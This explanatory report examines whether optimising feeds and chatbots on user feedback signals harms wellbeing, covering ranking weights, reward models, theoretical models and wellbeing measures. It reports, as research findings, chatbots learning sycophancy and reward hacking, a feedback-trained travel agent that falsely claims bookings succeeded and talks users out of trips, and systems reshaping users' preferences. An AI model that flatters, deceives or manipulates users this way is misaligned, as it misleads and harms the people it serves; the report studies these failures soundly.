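# Does optimising on user feedback signals harm user wellbeing?

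## Feedback signals, and how their weights decide what users get

A feedback signal is anything a user does or says that a system records and learns from, such as a click, a like, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Social media companies use these signals to decide which posts come first in a feed, and AI companies use them to train chatbots. The signals are plentiful and easy to collect. They are also proxies, meaning measurable quantities that a company optimises in place of what it wants. Critics worry that years of optimising on a proxy leave people worse off, even while the company's metrics improve. Wellbeing here means how well a person's life is going for them. Researchers measure it through life satisfaction, mood, sense of purpose, symptoms or later regret.

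X (formerly Twitter) fills its For You feed using a recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. The system picks about 35 posts from a few thousand candidates. A friend's photograph of a new flat may compete with a stranger's political jibe for the same slot, and which one appears can depend on how much weight the system gives a likely reply relative to a likely like.

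A ChatGPT user might ask whether to leave a steady job and open a café. The model could answer with warm encouragement, or with questions about savings and rent. Which answer it tends to give depends on its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour.

A weight is a number that sets how much a signal counts in a ranking score or training reward. Reweighting means changing these numbers or adding a new signal.

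### Who gives which signal, how often and how soon

The first recommender systems asked people for their opinion. GroupLens, which sorted posts on the discussion network Usenet in the 1990s, had readers rate each post with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop of researchers and platform staff. Most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to things users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using click histories to select stories. Companies now use four broad kinds of signal.

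| Kind | Examples | Who gives it | How often | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | clicks, replies, shares, watch time, return visits | every user, mostly without thinking of it as feedback | on nearly every item | seconds; days or weeks for return visits |
| Ratings | thumbs-up, heart, stars, "not interested" | the few users who bother | on a small share of items | seconds to minutes |
| Pairwise choices | picking the better of two replies | paid annotators, or users who see two replies side by side | only when someone sets up the comparison | right after reading |
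| Survey answers | "Was this worth your time?" | users who agree to answer | rarest of all | from moments to months, depending on the question |

Behavioural signals of use are called engagement. Approval means a user's rating of a chatbot's reply, given as a thumbs up or down, a heart or a preference between two replies. A like on a social media post resembles a rating, but platforms count it as engagement.

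Some feedback signals are much rarer than others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart on roughly one message in a thousand. Platform staff at the 2020 workshop said that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust a control that shapes their feed. Surveys can cover almost any topic, but people who get too many questions stop answering, and those who do answer differ from those who don't. Platforms usually get round this by training a model on the answers they receive, to predict how other users would have answered. Partnership on AI notes that the predicted answers can then enter the ranking score alongside predicted clicks and likes. The survey becomes another weighted signal, and errors in the predictions affect what appears in the feed.

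Signals also differ in what they reveal. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report on recommender systems, places them on four scales: from impulsive to deliberate, from effortless to onerous, from inferred preference (what users' behaviour suggests they want) to stated preference (what they say they want when asked), and from ambiguous to clear. A signal can be deliberate and effortful but still ambiguous. Writing a long comment, for example, takes effort and some thought, but people comment both on what they love and on what they can't stand. Facebook's emoji reactions were ambiguous in the same way. Facebook counted each one, including the angry face, as five likes because a reaction took an extra step and so marked a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). But that impression wasn't necessarily favourable. Facebook cut the value to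 one and a half likes in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*.

Delay matters because, to learn from a signal, a system has to tie it to the item or reply that caused it. A heart is attached to one message, but a user's decision to come back next week might be influenced by any of the forty messages before it, or by none of them. Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals are much harder to model. Systems therefore tend to rely mostly on fast signals.

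### The ranking formula

A large platform builds a feed in stages, which Moehring and colleagues set out in order. It removes posts that break its rules, gathers a pool of candidates, gives each candidate a score for this particular user, sorts by score, and then reshuffles a little for variety. The weights enter at the scoring stage, usually in a formula like this:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + …

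P(like) is a machine-learning model's estimate, learned from data, of the chance that this user will like this post, and w(like) is the weight that people at the company have chosen for likes.

Suppose two posts compete for the top slot. Post A is pleasant and post B is provocative.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score, both weights 1 | Score, comments at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
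| B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Post A ranks first when the weights are equal, but post B ranks first by a wide margin when comments are weighted at 15, even though the posts and the reader are the same. A leads by 0.05 on likes and trails by 0.02 on comments, so B overtakes it once a comment counts more than 2.5 times as much as a like. Only the ratio of the weights affects the order, since doubling both weights doubles both scores.

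Platforms have used ratios well above 2.5. In Facebook's 2018 redesign, a like earned one point and a significant comment 30, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design*. X's notes, published with its feed code, describe the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. In August 2026 X released much more of the system, including the signal weights, though *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari, 2026) notes that it withheld the parts that use its Grok model to predict rule-breaking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through produced with AI help, counts about sixty predicted actions in the August code. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234.

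Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received, so the claim that circulated about one report cancelling 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong. Rare actions also need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a given reader has a 5% chance of liking a typical post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, then at X's weights each term adds 0.025 to the score, because the tenfold weight on replies only offsets their being ten times rarer. An action's effect on ranking depends on its weight multiplied by how much its predicted probability varies from post to post. An outsider who knows the weights but not the predictions can therefore tell the direction of a weight change's effect, but not its size.

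X's treatment of replies illustrates reweighting. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported in August 2026 that replies make up under seven per cent of interactions on X. Angry replies count as replies, and Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said publicly that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to people seeing posts that enraged them. He said the company had since boosted it 15-fold for friends' posts. The walk-through of the code shows a fourfold increase instead, because X adds 15 to the base weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other.

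At X's ordinary weights, post A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10 and post B, the provocation, scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.175, so B ranks higher. If A comes from a mutual friend, its reply weight rises to 20 and its score to 0.25, so A ranks higher. The probabilities are made up and X sums many more terms, but the mechanism is the same. X can therefore change what users see by giving some replies more weight, while still counting the rest.

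Rules outside the weighted sum also affect what users get. In the August code, posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score, and an author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5%. Other platforms have no visible sum. They assign a value to each past action and train a neural network on those values to output a single score, a design that Moehring and colleagues also describe. The company's judgement about what a like is worth is still part of the system, but it is in the training labels, where it is harder to find.

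Published weights also go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed that platforms adjust such weights often, and that Twitter had already updated its file once since releasing the code. The weights in the 2026 release have changed too. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code, a user named Mick puts the weight on "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −55.72 a few months later, when the weight on a like was 0.708. The August figures are therefore best read as an example of how the weighting works.

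### From signals to a chatbot's replies

A feed selects from existing posts, but a chatbot writes its own text, so the weights have to act earlier, during training. User feedback usually comes in at the reinforcement learning stage, where the model writes several replies to a prompt, some process scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. No company can hire enough people to score every reply, so companies train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how each reply would be rated, and use that prediction as the score.

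When the data are pairwise choices, the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model gives each reply a number r, and the formula turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means that people are expected to choose A about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only gaps, the reward model learns which of two replies people prefer, but not whether either reply is good.

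Yes/no reactions need a different training loss. The reward model outputs a probability p that a reply will get a reaction such as a heart, and training minimises −log p for replies that got one and −log(1 − p) for replies that did not. Han and colleagues built their heart predictor for Meta this way, but trained their helpfulness model with Bradley-Terry on annotators' choices. A weakness of this method is that a reply without a heart counts the same whether the user was delighted with it and closed the app without reacting or was annoyed by it.

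The company then combines several rewards, along these lines:

total = w(help) × helpfulness + w(safe) × safety + w(appr) × approval − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities over replies have moved from those of the starting model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets how heavily drift is penalised. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for replies fairly similar to those it learned from. Without it, the model will find odd replies that score well but don't do what the reward was meant to encourage, a failure called reward hacking.

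In the café example, suppose the candid reply scores 0.8 on helpfulness with a 0.2 chance of a thumbs-up, and the flattering reply scores 0.7 with a 0.5 chance. Both are equally safe, so safety doesn't affect the comparison. With no weight on approval, the candid reply wins by 0.8 to 0.7. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.95 to 0.90. The order changes at a weight of one third. Favouring the flattering reply is sycophancy, which means agreement or praise where correction or doubt is called for. Here it results from a modest-looking weight on approval, without anyone asking for it.

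Training can also turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose that 60% of people pick the flattering reply over the candid one. The Bradley-Terry model converts that into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training maximises this reward minus β times the drift from the starting model, the optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of flattery against candour by e^(gap/β). That factor is 1.5 at β = 1 and about 58 at β = 0.1. So the chatbot needn't flatter 60% of the time; its rate depends heavily on β, which users never see, and on how often the starting model flattered.

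### Why a new signal dilutes the old ones

Adding a signal usually reduces the influence of the existing ones, even though their weights stay the same. Han and colleagues fixed the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and tried approval weights of up to 0.3. With approval at 0.3, helpfulness falls from 70% of the total weight to 54%, and safety from 30% to 23%. This changes the result only when the signals disagree, as they do over the café. Approval then decides some of the cases that helpfulness used to decide.

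Training also limits how far the model may move. In a simple picture, the model can move a fixed distance, and the direction that improves helpfulness is at right angles to the one that improves approval. If only helpfulness counts, the model moves entirely in that direction. With equal weights, the best path is the diagonal, and helpfulness gets 71% of its former gain even though the two goals don't conflict. (If the company fixes how heavily drift is penalised instead of capping the total, only a conflicting reward reduces the other gains in this picture, and an unrelated one doesn't.) Meta's team described its trade-off as a shared optimisation budget, and OpenAI believes that a new thumbs-up signal helped to weaken its primary reward in one ChatGPT update. Feeds have a simpler version of this limit, because a screen has a fixed number of slots and every post that rises pushes another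 down.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The debate over whether optimising on user feedback harms wellbeing involves three separate claims: that using a product affects wellbeing, that a feedback signal changes what the product does, and that this change affects wellbeing. A person can accept any one of them and reject the others. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence for one as proof of another.

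Developers have a few standard tests. An offline evaluation uses stored data, fixed prompts or simulated users rather than real users. An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on real users. A holdout is a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for months so that developers can see slow effects. Each test can detect only effects on what its designers measure, so an A/B test that records only thumbs-up rates tests only for approval, however many people take part.

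To show that using a product affects wellbeing, researchers need to randomly assign people to use it or go without it, then ask both groups how they are doing. Allcott and colleagues did this by paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and Partnership on AI summarises the result as a slight increase in wellbeing. Because everyone who stays on Facebook sees its current ranking, such a trial can't show whether any benefit of leaving comes from avoiding the ranking, no longer seeing other people's holiday photographs, or getting back sleep lost to scrolling.

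Whether a signal changes the system is the easiest of these questions to study, and answering it requires no measure of wellbeing. A developer can score the same candidate posts under the old and new weights, or give the same prompts to two models that differ only in one reward, and compare the results. The main weakness of this method is that people adapt to the system. Moehring and colleagues point out that content creators shape their posts to rank well. A comparison on stored posts misses this, and an A/B test on one per cent of users largely misses it too, because creators have little reason to change their habits for so small an audience.

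Only the claim that the change affects wellbeing bears directly on whether optimising on feedback does harm, and it requires the most evidence. Researchers would have to randomise the weights, keep the rest of the product the same, and track people's wellbeing for long enough to detect any meaningful effect. Evidence that using a product affects wellbeing and that a signal changes what users get isn't enough. Suppose leaving a platform helps people because they sleep more, and a new weight swaps one sort of political post for another without changing how long anyone scrolls. Then use does harm and the weight changes the feed, but that change may not affect wellbeing. Conversely, a chatbot might be a comfort to lonely users on balance, while its approval weight makes it a worse adviser than it could have been.

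A good test also has to look for two kinds of harm. Moehring and colleagues distinguish harm from particular items, such as posts that encourage self-harm, from harm from overall use, such as compulsive use or lost sleep, where no single item is objectionable. A weight can cause either kind, and a company that checks only individual items will miss the second.

Partnership on AI describes a method recommended in the engineering standard IEEE 7010, which is to measure users' wellbeing before and after a product change and compare the difference with that in a control group of non-users. This is better than having no control group, but non-users differ from users, and their wellbeing may be changing differently for unrelated reasons. A randomly chosen holdout of users who stay on the old weights avoids this problem, because they are otherwise similar to the users who get the new ones. Moehring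 and colleagues want platforms to run such holdouts continuously, for at least twelve months at a time, and to publish the results.

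## Why a feedback signal and wellbeing can come apart

Companies have sound reasons to optimise on feedback signals, and any account of harm has to explain where those reasons stop applying.

### The case for trusting the signals

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Someone who finishes a cookery video and looks for another probably likes cookery videos, and knows their own tastes better than an engineer does. If so, clicks and watch time are evidence that users benefit, and a ranking that increases both makes users better off.

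*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models this gain. A weak recommender offers each viewer the most popular title, and she may switch off. A stronger one offers the title that suits her best, so she is more likely to watch. However, the extra viewing in the model comes from people who would have switched off if the recommendation had not added to the title's appeal. These viewers gain if the added appeal represents saved search time, but may not if it represents a nudge. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), also about Netflix, argues that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but makes no precise welfare claim because different mechanisms could produce the same choices.

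There is experimental support too. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues found substantial, though uneven, gains from personalised rankings over a bestseller list. The gains were in consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. Economists usually estimate this from people's choices, so results like this tend to rely on revealed preference without testing it.

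Users can also leave a platform. The essay *Ranking by engagement* (2023) reports that company leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally sacrifice a lot of engagement for more daily users. On this argument, a company that made people miserable would lose users, and would learn this from its own experiments.

Ratings catch real faults. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) criticise training chatbots on approval, but they accept that it works well when people can judge success immediately. A user can tell straight away whether an answer followed her instructions, explained something clearly or produced code that runs.

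Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, showed 806 American Twitter users the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them and the ten latest from accounts they followed, and asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The algorithm's picks did slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. This only weakly supports the defence of optimising on engagement, given how strongly the algorithm affects the time people spend on the platform. The algorithm's political picks did worse than political tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. For political tweets, what people engaged with differed from what they said they wanted.

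### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. The paper assumes that the platform's only goal is to make users happy, so the problem it describes comes from treating behaviour as a record of what people want, not from the pursuit of profit.

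In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user scrolls through items one at a time, and two selves share control. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it stays interested after each item with probability q. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The impulsive self ignores all this. Each item hooks it with probability p, which the researchers call the content's moreishness. If it is hooked, the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue.

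A session therefore has two parts. While her interest lasts, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W on each. She then overruns by p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each, because she gets nothing from them. Altogether:

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Take W = 1 and v = 1.5, and suppose the company tries two different changes to the same feed.

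| Feed | p | q | Items seen | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1/2 | 4/5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
| More moreish | 2/3 | 4/5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 1/2 | 5/6 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 − 1 = 2.0 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from six items to seven. One reduces what the user gets from the visit by two thirds, and the other makes her better off. The company can't distinguish between them using average session length.

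If p rises to 3/4, a visit is worth −0.5. The reflective self anticipates this and stays away, so engagement falls abruptly from more than seven items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. They also prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, sessions are longest when a visit is worth exactly zero to the user.

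Moreish content can also be good for people. If v = 1.5 + 0.8p and q is still 4/5, the value of a visit rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 1/2, then falls to zero near p = 0.86. Time spent is a good guide to value only while value is rising. It is fairly safe throughout if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. It can also fail without any compulsion, as when a user sits through a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

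Using retention as the signal solves only part of this problem. The user in the second row of the table still comes back, because 0.5 is better than nothing. People with better alternatives will leave before she does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching for longer sessions among fewer visitors.

Feedback signals may also over-represent the impulsive self. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions, especially when people produce many of them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) assumes a more powerful reflective self, which decides whether to engage with each recommendation, while the impulsive self decides only for how long. The paper examines how far ahead a user must look to steer the algorithm towards her own interests.

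The approach depends on treating what people want on reflection as what they really want. That is easy to accept in the case of someone who scrolls until three in the morning, but harder in the case of someone who disapproves of pleasures that do her no harm.

If divided preferences matter in practice, people should report spending longer than they want to, and suggesting a break should sharply cut their time and leave them more satisfied. The explanation would look weak if breaks had little effect, or if people valued their longest sessions most. Milli and colleagues' result for political tweets fits the explanation, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

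### Goods missing from the score

Optimisation can also hurt a user whose wishes are consistent, if the score leaves out something she cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the case where people care about several goods and the score counts only some of them. Their example is a recommender system whose total value is the sum of four goods: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the amounts of the four goods can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are hard to measure, and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score.

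Some invented starting values show what happens next.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Community | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout. Total value also rises at first, because the system trades a little of what was plentiful for more of what was scarce, but it later falls below its starting level. A company that checked midway would correctly find that optimisation had helped.

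Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles anywhere, it leaves every omitted good at its lowest possible level. In the table that level is zero, so the damage stops at 14.1. They also prove that the loss can exceed any limit, but this stronger result needs several assumptions:

- The proxy stays fixed and the system optimises it indefinitely.
- The goods compete, so that beyond some point more of one means less of another.
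- Pushing far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or not worth the cost, as happens with diminishing returns.
- At least one omitted good can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains.

Real platforms don't fully meet these conditions. They revise their weights, as X did within months of publishing them, and no system optimises for ever. Revising the proxy can also help in the model. Each step leaves people better off if the proxy always covers the goods that matter most at the time, the system wastes nothing, and people update the proxy before much has changed. Holding the omitted goods constant also works, but a designer would have to know what they were.

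A score can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple case, that even a small reward for a step on the way to a goal can keep an optimiser at that step. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 but is possible only once in a hundred steps, and a mistaken reward gives 5 for each step spent at the halfway point. The optimiser then gets more by waiting there than by pursuing the goal, which gives only about 1 a step. Return visits could work like this for a chatbot. People come back to get help with a problem, and if a company rewards its model for the visits themselves, the model may score higher by leaving the problem unsolved.

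If this mechanism is right, things that aren't in the score, such as sleep or time with friends, will decline after an early period in which everything seems to improve. When a company adds one of them to the score, the losses will shift to the things still left out. If the unscored things held steady through years of heavier optimisation, that would be evidence against the mechanism, because it would suggest that they don't compete with the scored ones.

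### Picking the highest score also picks the error

Even a proxy that omits nothing and is right on average is misleading when a system uses it to pick the highest-scoring posts. Suppose each post's score equals its true value to the reader plus a random error. Posts with the highest scores tend to have positive errors as well as high value, so the top post's score usually overstates its value.

Suppose a post's score is its value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring post out of ten will score about 2.2 on average, and the best out of a thousand about 4.6. On average, half of each score is value and half is error. Choosing from a thousand posts instead of ten roughly doubles the overstatement, but it still tends to give the reader a better post. This kind of error makes a company overestimate its results,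 but it doesn't hurt anyone.

Harm requires larger errors, and they must make harmful posts score highly. Suppose instead that 99% of posts have true values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that the score measures these values exactly. The other 1% are bait posts, which each score 12 but are worth −5 to the reader.

| Posts to choose from | Chance that the top post is bait | Average true value of the top post |
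|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 7.7 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | −5.0 |

Suppose a score is right for 99 posts in every 100 and overrates the other one, which is bait. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten posts will usually serve the reader well, but choosing from a thousand will almost always turn up bait. X chooses from a few thousand candidates for each feed. A chatbot produces far more replies than that during training, which is why training includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant that sorts such failures into four types under Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

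Combining several signals helps if their errors are unrelated, since a post is unlikely to score too high on all of them. It helps much less if the errors have a common cause. Outrage, for example, can raise replies, shares and watch time together.

A company could test for this by sampling posts or replies from every level of the score and asking people for a careful judgement that played no part in the scoring. The overstatement should be larger at higher scores, and should increase as the pool gets larger or training continues. If the careful judgements rose in step with the score all the way to the top, selection would not be a serious problem for that system.

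### Ratings that come too early, or from people who can't see

The café owner from the earlier example rates the chatbot's encouragement on the evening she reads it, but she has to pay the rent for years afterwards. Anderson and colleagues argue that single-session ratings favour replies that feel supportive in the moment, while regret, progress towards goals and better relationships show up days or weeks later and are recorded only if someone asks about them. By then, they are also hard to trace to a particular reply.

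Delay matters partly because people can't always foresee the consequences, but sometimes they can't even see what has already happened. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a chatbot that books travel with a tool hidden from the user. When the tool returns an error, users tend to give negative feedback if the chatbot admits it, but they are pleased if it claims that the booking went through, because they can't tell that it didn't. After training on feedback from simulated users, the model learned to claim success and to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

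Asking users for another rating later gives consequences time to appear, but it helps only with those that reach users and that they can trace to the advice. A traveller with no ticket will find out at the airport. A user whose assistant skipped a cheaper flight without telling her may never find out, and in that case her rating a year later will be just as high.

Users' early and late ratings of the same replies should differ most for personal advice and least for questions whose answers they can check immediately. Users should also give lower ratings to work with hidden failures once they see a record of what the system did. If late ratings matched early ones even for major decisions, and seeing the records didn't change users' ratings, there would be little reason to worry about this mechanism.

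### Changing the user

A system can also raise its score by changing the user's preferences instead of satisfying the existing ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one counts as −100 by his current preferences, but it also turns him into a believer, and each further one counts as +100 by his new preferences.

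If doing nothing scores zero, the plan of showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur, and looks three or more steps ahead, will therefore convert him. It doesn't have to intend this, because converting him is part of the highest-scoring plan. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person could, a system that looks far enough ahead scores highest by changing them.

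Optimising over a longer horizon can remove one harmful incentive and create another. A system that optimises only one step ahead may choose clickbait because the loss of trust comes later, and Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence on users possible and gives that influence more time to increase the system's reward.

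Sticking to the user's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. A therapy chatbot that did so would keep encouraging any unhealthy thinking its user had endorsed at the start. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, including the original, current and final ones. Each rule either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. One rule permits only actions that every version of the person would prefer over having no system, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

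The numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether a change harmed someone. A good teacher could produce the same −100 and +100 with a child who hates piano practice at first and later loves it. Calling Bob's conversion harmful requires either a judgement about which of his two sets of preferences deserves more weight, or evidence that his life has got worse by some other measure.

Satisfaction surveys are a poor test of this mechanism because users whose preferences have changed approve of the change. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. To make that comparison, researchers could record what a group of people want and value, give a random half of them the system, and ask everyone again months later. Harmful influence should move users towards whatever earns the system a higher score, in ways they would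 have rejected at the start. This explanation would fail if both halves changed in the same way, or if the users' changes were unrelated to the score.

### Possible harm, unknown size

Each of these mechanisms is coherent, and some surely operate somewhere, but how much they matter depends on quantities that the models take as given. Kleinberg and colleagues' equations can describe a harmful or a beneficial feed depending on p, q and v, and the theory doesn't provide those values for TikTok or ChatGPT. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's strongest result concerns indefinite optimisation, so it doesn't establish how soon a platform passes the midway point. The theorem about influence assumes that the system can change the person.

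The size of the loss is just as uncertain. In the first example, the user of the moreish feed loses the time it takes to view one extra item. If the items are twenty-second videos, the loss would hardly show up in a study of life satisfaction. If she views extra items every night and sleeps less as a result, the same equation describes a serious harm. The models also measure loss in terms of what a user wants or values, and a person can get less of what she wants from an app without her mood, symptoms or sense of purpose getting worse. Theory can therefore establish that optimising on feedback might harm wellbeing, but we need measurements of people to find out how often it does and by how much.

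## How wellbeing is measured, and what trials of leaving social media show

How researchers measure wellbeing depends partly on what they think it is. Philosophers have three main accounts. Hedonists hold that a life goes well when it contains more pleasure than pain, which means measuring mood. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want, so researchers can ask people how satisfied they are, or find out what they would pay to keep something. The flourishing account, which goes back to Aristotle, holds that friendship, competence and purpose are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them, so researchers have to ask about each one.

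Severe depression is bad on every account of wellbeing, so the choice of account often makes no difference. Anderson and colleagues describe cases where it does. An athlete is in physical discomfort but proud of a personal record, while someone else is enjoying scrolling through social media with a snack, aware that it isn't good for them. If a researcher texted both to ask how they felt at that moment, the person scrolling might well give the higher rating.

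### The questions researchers ask

Each row below gives one common version of an instrument. Trials of chatbots use many of the same scales.

| What it measures | Sample question or statement | Scoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (Satisfaction With Life Scale) | "I am satisfied with my life" | five statements, 1 to 7 each; total 5 to 35 | slow to move |
| Mood (PANAS) | How far have you felt "upset" this week? | ten positive and ten negative words, 1 to 5 each; two totals of 10 to 50 | relies on memory; leaves out purpose |
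| Mood in the moment (repeated prompts) | How happy do you feel right now? | often 1 to 10, averaged over many prompts | people ignore prompts when busy or upset |
| General wellbeing (WHO-5) | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | five statements about the past two weeks, 0 to 5 each; total × 4 gives 0 to 100 | doesn't show what caused a change |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | How often have you had little interest or pleasure in doing things? | nine symptoms, 0 to 3 each; total 0 to 27 | little room for healthy people to improve |
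| Loneliness (three-item UCLA scale) | How often do you feel left out? | 1 to 3 each; total 3 to 9 | coarse |
| Compulsive use (Bergen scale) | How often have you tried to cut down without success? | six questions, 1 to 5 each; total 6 to 30 | no agreed cut-off |
| Later regret (Decision Regret Scale) | "I regret the choice that was made" | five statements, 1 to 5 each, rescaled to 0 to 100 | hindsight and guilt |
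| Value placed on a product | What is the least you would accept to give it up for four weeks? | dollars | habit and income affect the answer |

Someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 4 to the WHO-5 statements has a total of 14, which is multiplied by 4 to give a score of 56 out of 100. Clinicians commonly treat a score of 50 or below as a reason to check for depression. Moving one answer by one step changes the score by 4 points, so one person's score can't change by less than that, although the average of a large group can.

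The scales are also sensitive to different kinds of change. In a general sample, most people score near the bottom of the PHQ-9, so a product change that helped them would barely lower their scores. Life satisfaction scores have plenty of room to change, but people tend to base them on their job, health and marriage, which a month without an app won't alter. One question on the Bergen scale is about failed attempts to cut down, so a heavy user who has never tried to cut down scores low on it.

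Regret questions come closest to capturing the judgement of the reflective self described earlier, because people answer them after the impulse has passed. In a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook users engage more with posts close to breaking the rules, even when they later tell the company they don't like them. However, people may also report regret because they think they ought to feel it, particularly about time spent on a phone.

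People asked to name a price have a reason to bluff, so economists use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism to remove that incentive. Suppose a participant says she would leave TikTok for four weeks for at least $50. The researchers then draw an offer at random. If it is $70, she leaves and receives $70, and if it is $30, she stays and receives nothing. Claiming to need $80 wouldn't have raised her payment and would have made her miss the $70 offer, which she wanted. Her answer should therefore be honest, but she may still be wrong about how she would feel without the app.

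### What the scores hide

Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that short-term gains in wellbeing often fade as people adapt, and the same can happen with losses. A user who began sleeping badly two years ago may now rate her life as highly as she did before. Whether she is still worse off depends on the account of wellbeing. A hedonist would say the loss is over if her mood has also recovered. On the flourishing account, someone who has drifted away from her friends and stopped minding is still missing something. A survey score alone can't establish whether she is worse off, so a careful study also records things like sleep and time with friends.

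Non-response is a more practical problem, because average reported wellbeing will be too high if the people a product makes miserable stop answering surveys. Comparing two randomly assigned groups helps only if people drop out of both at similar rates and for similar reasons.

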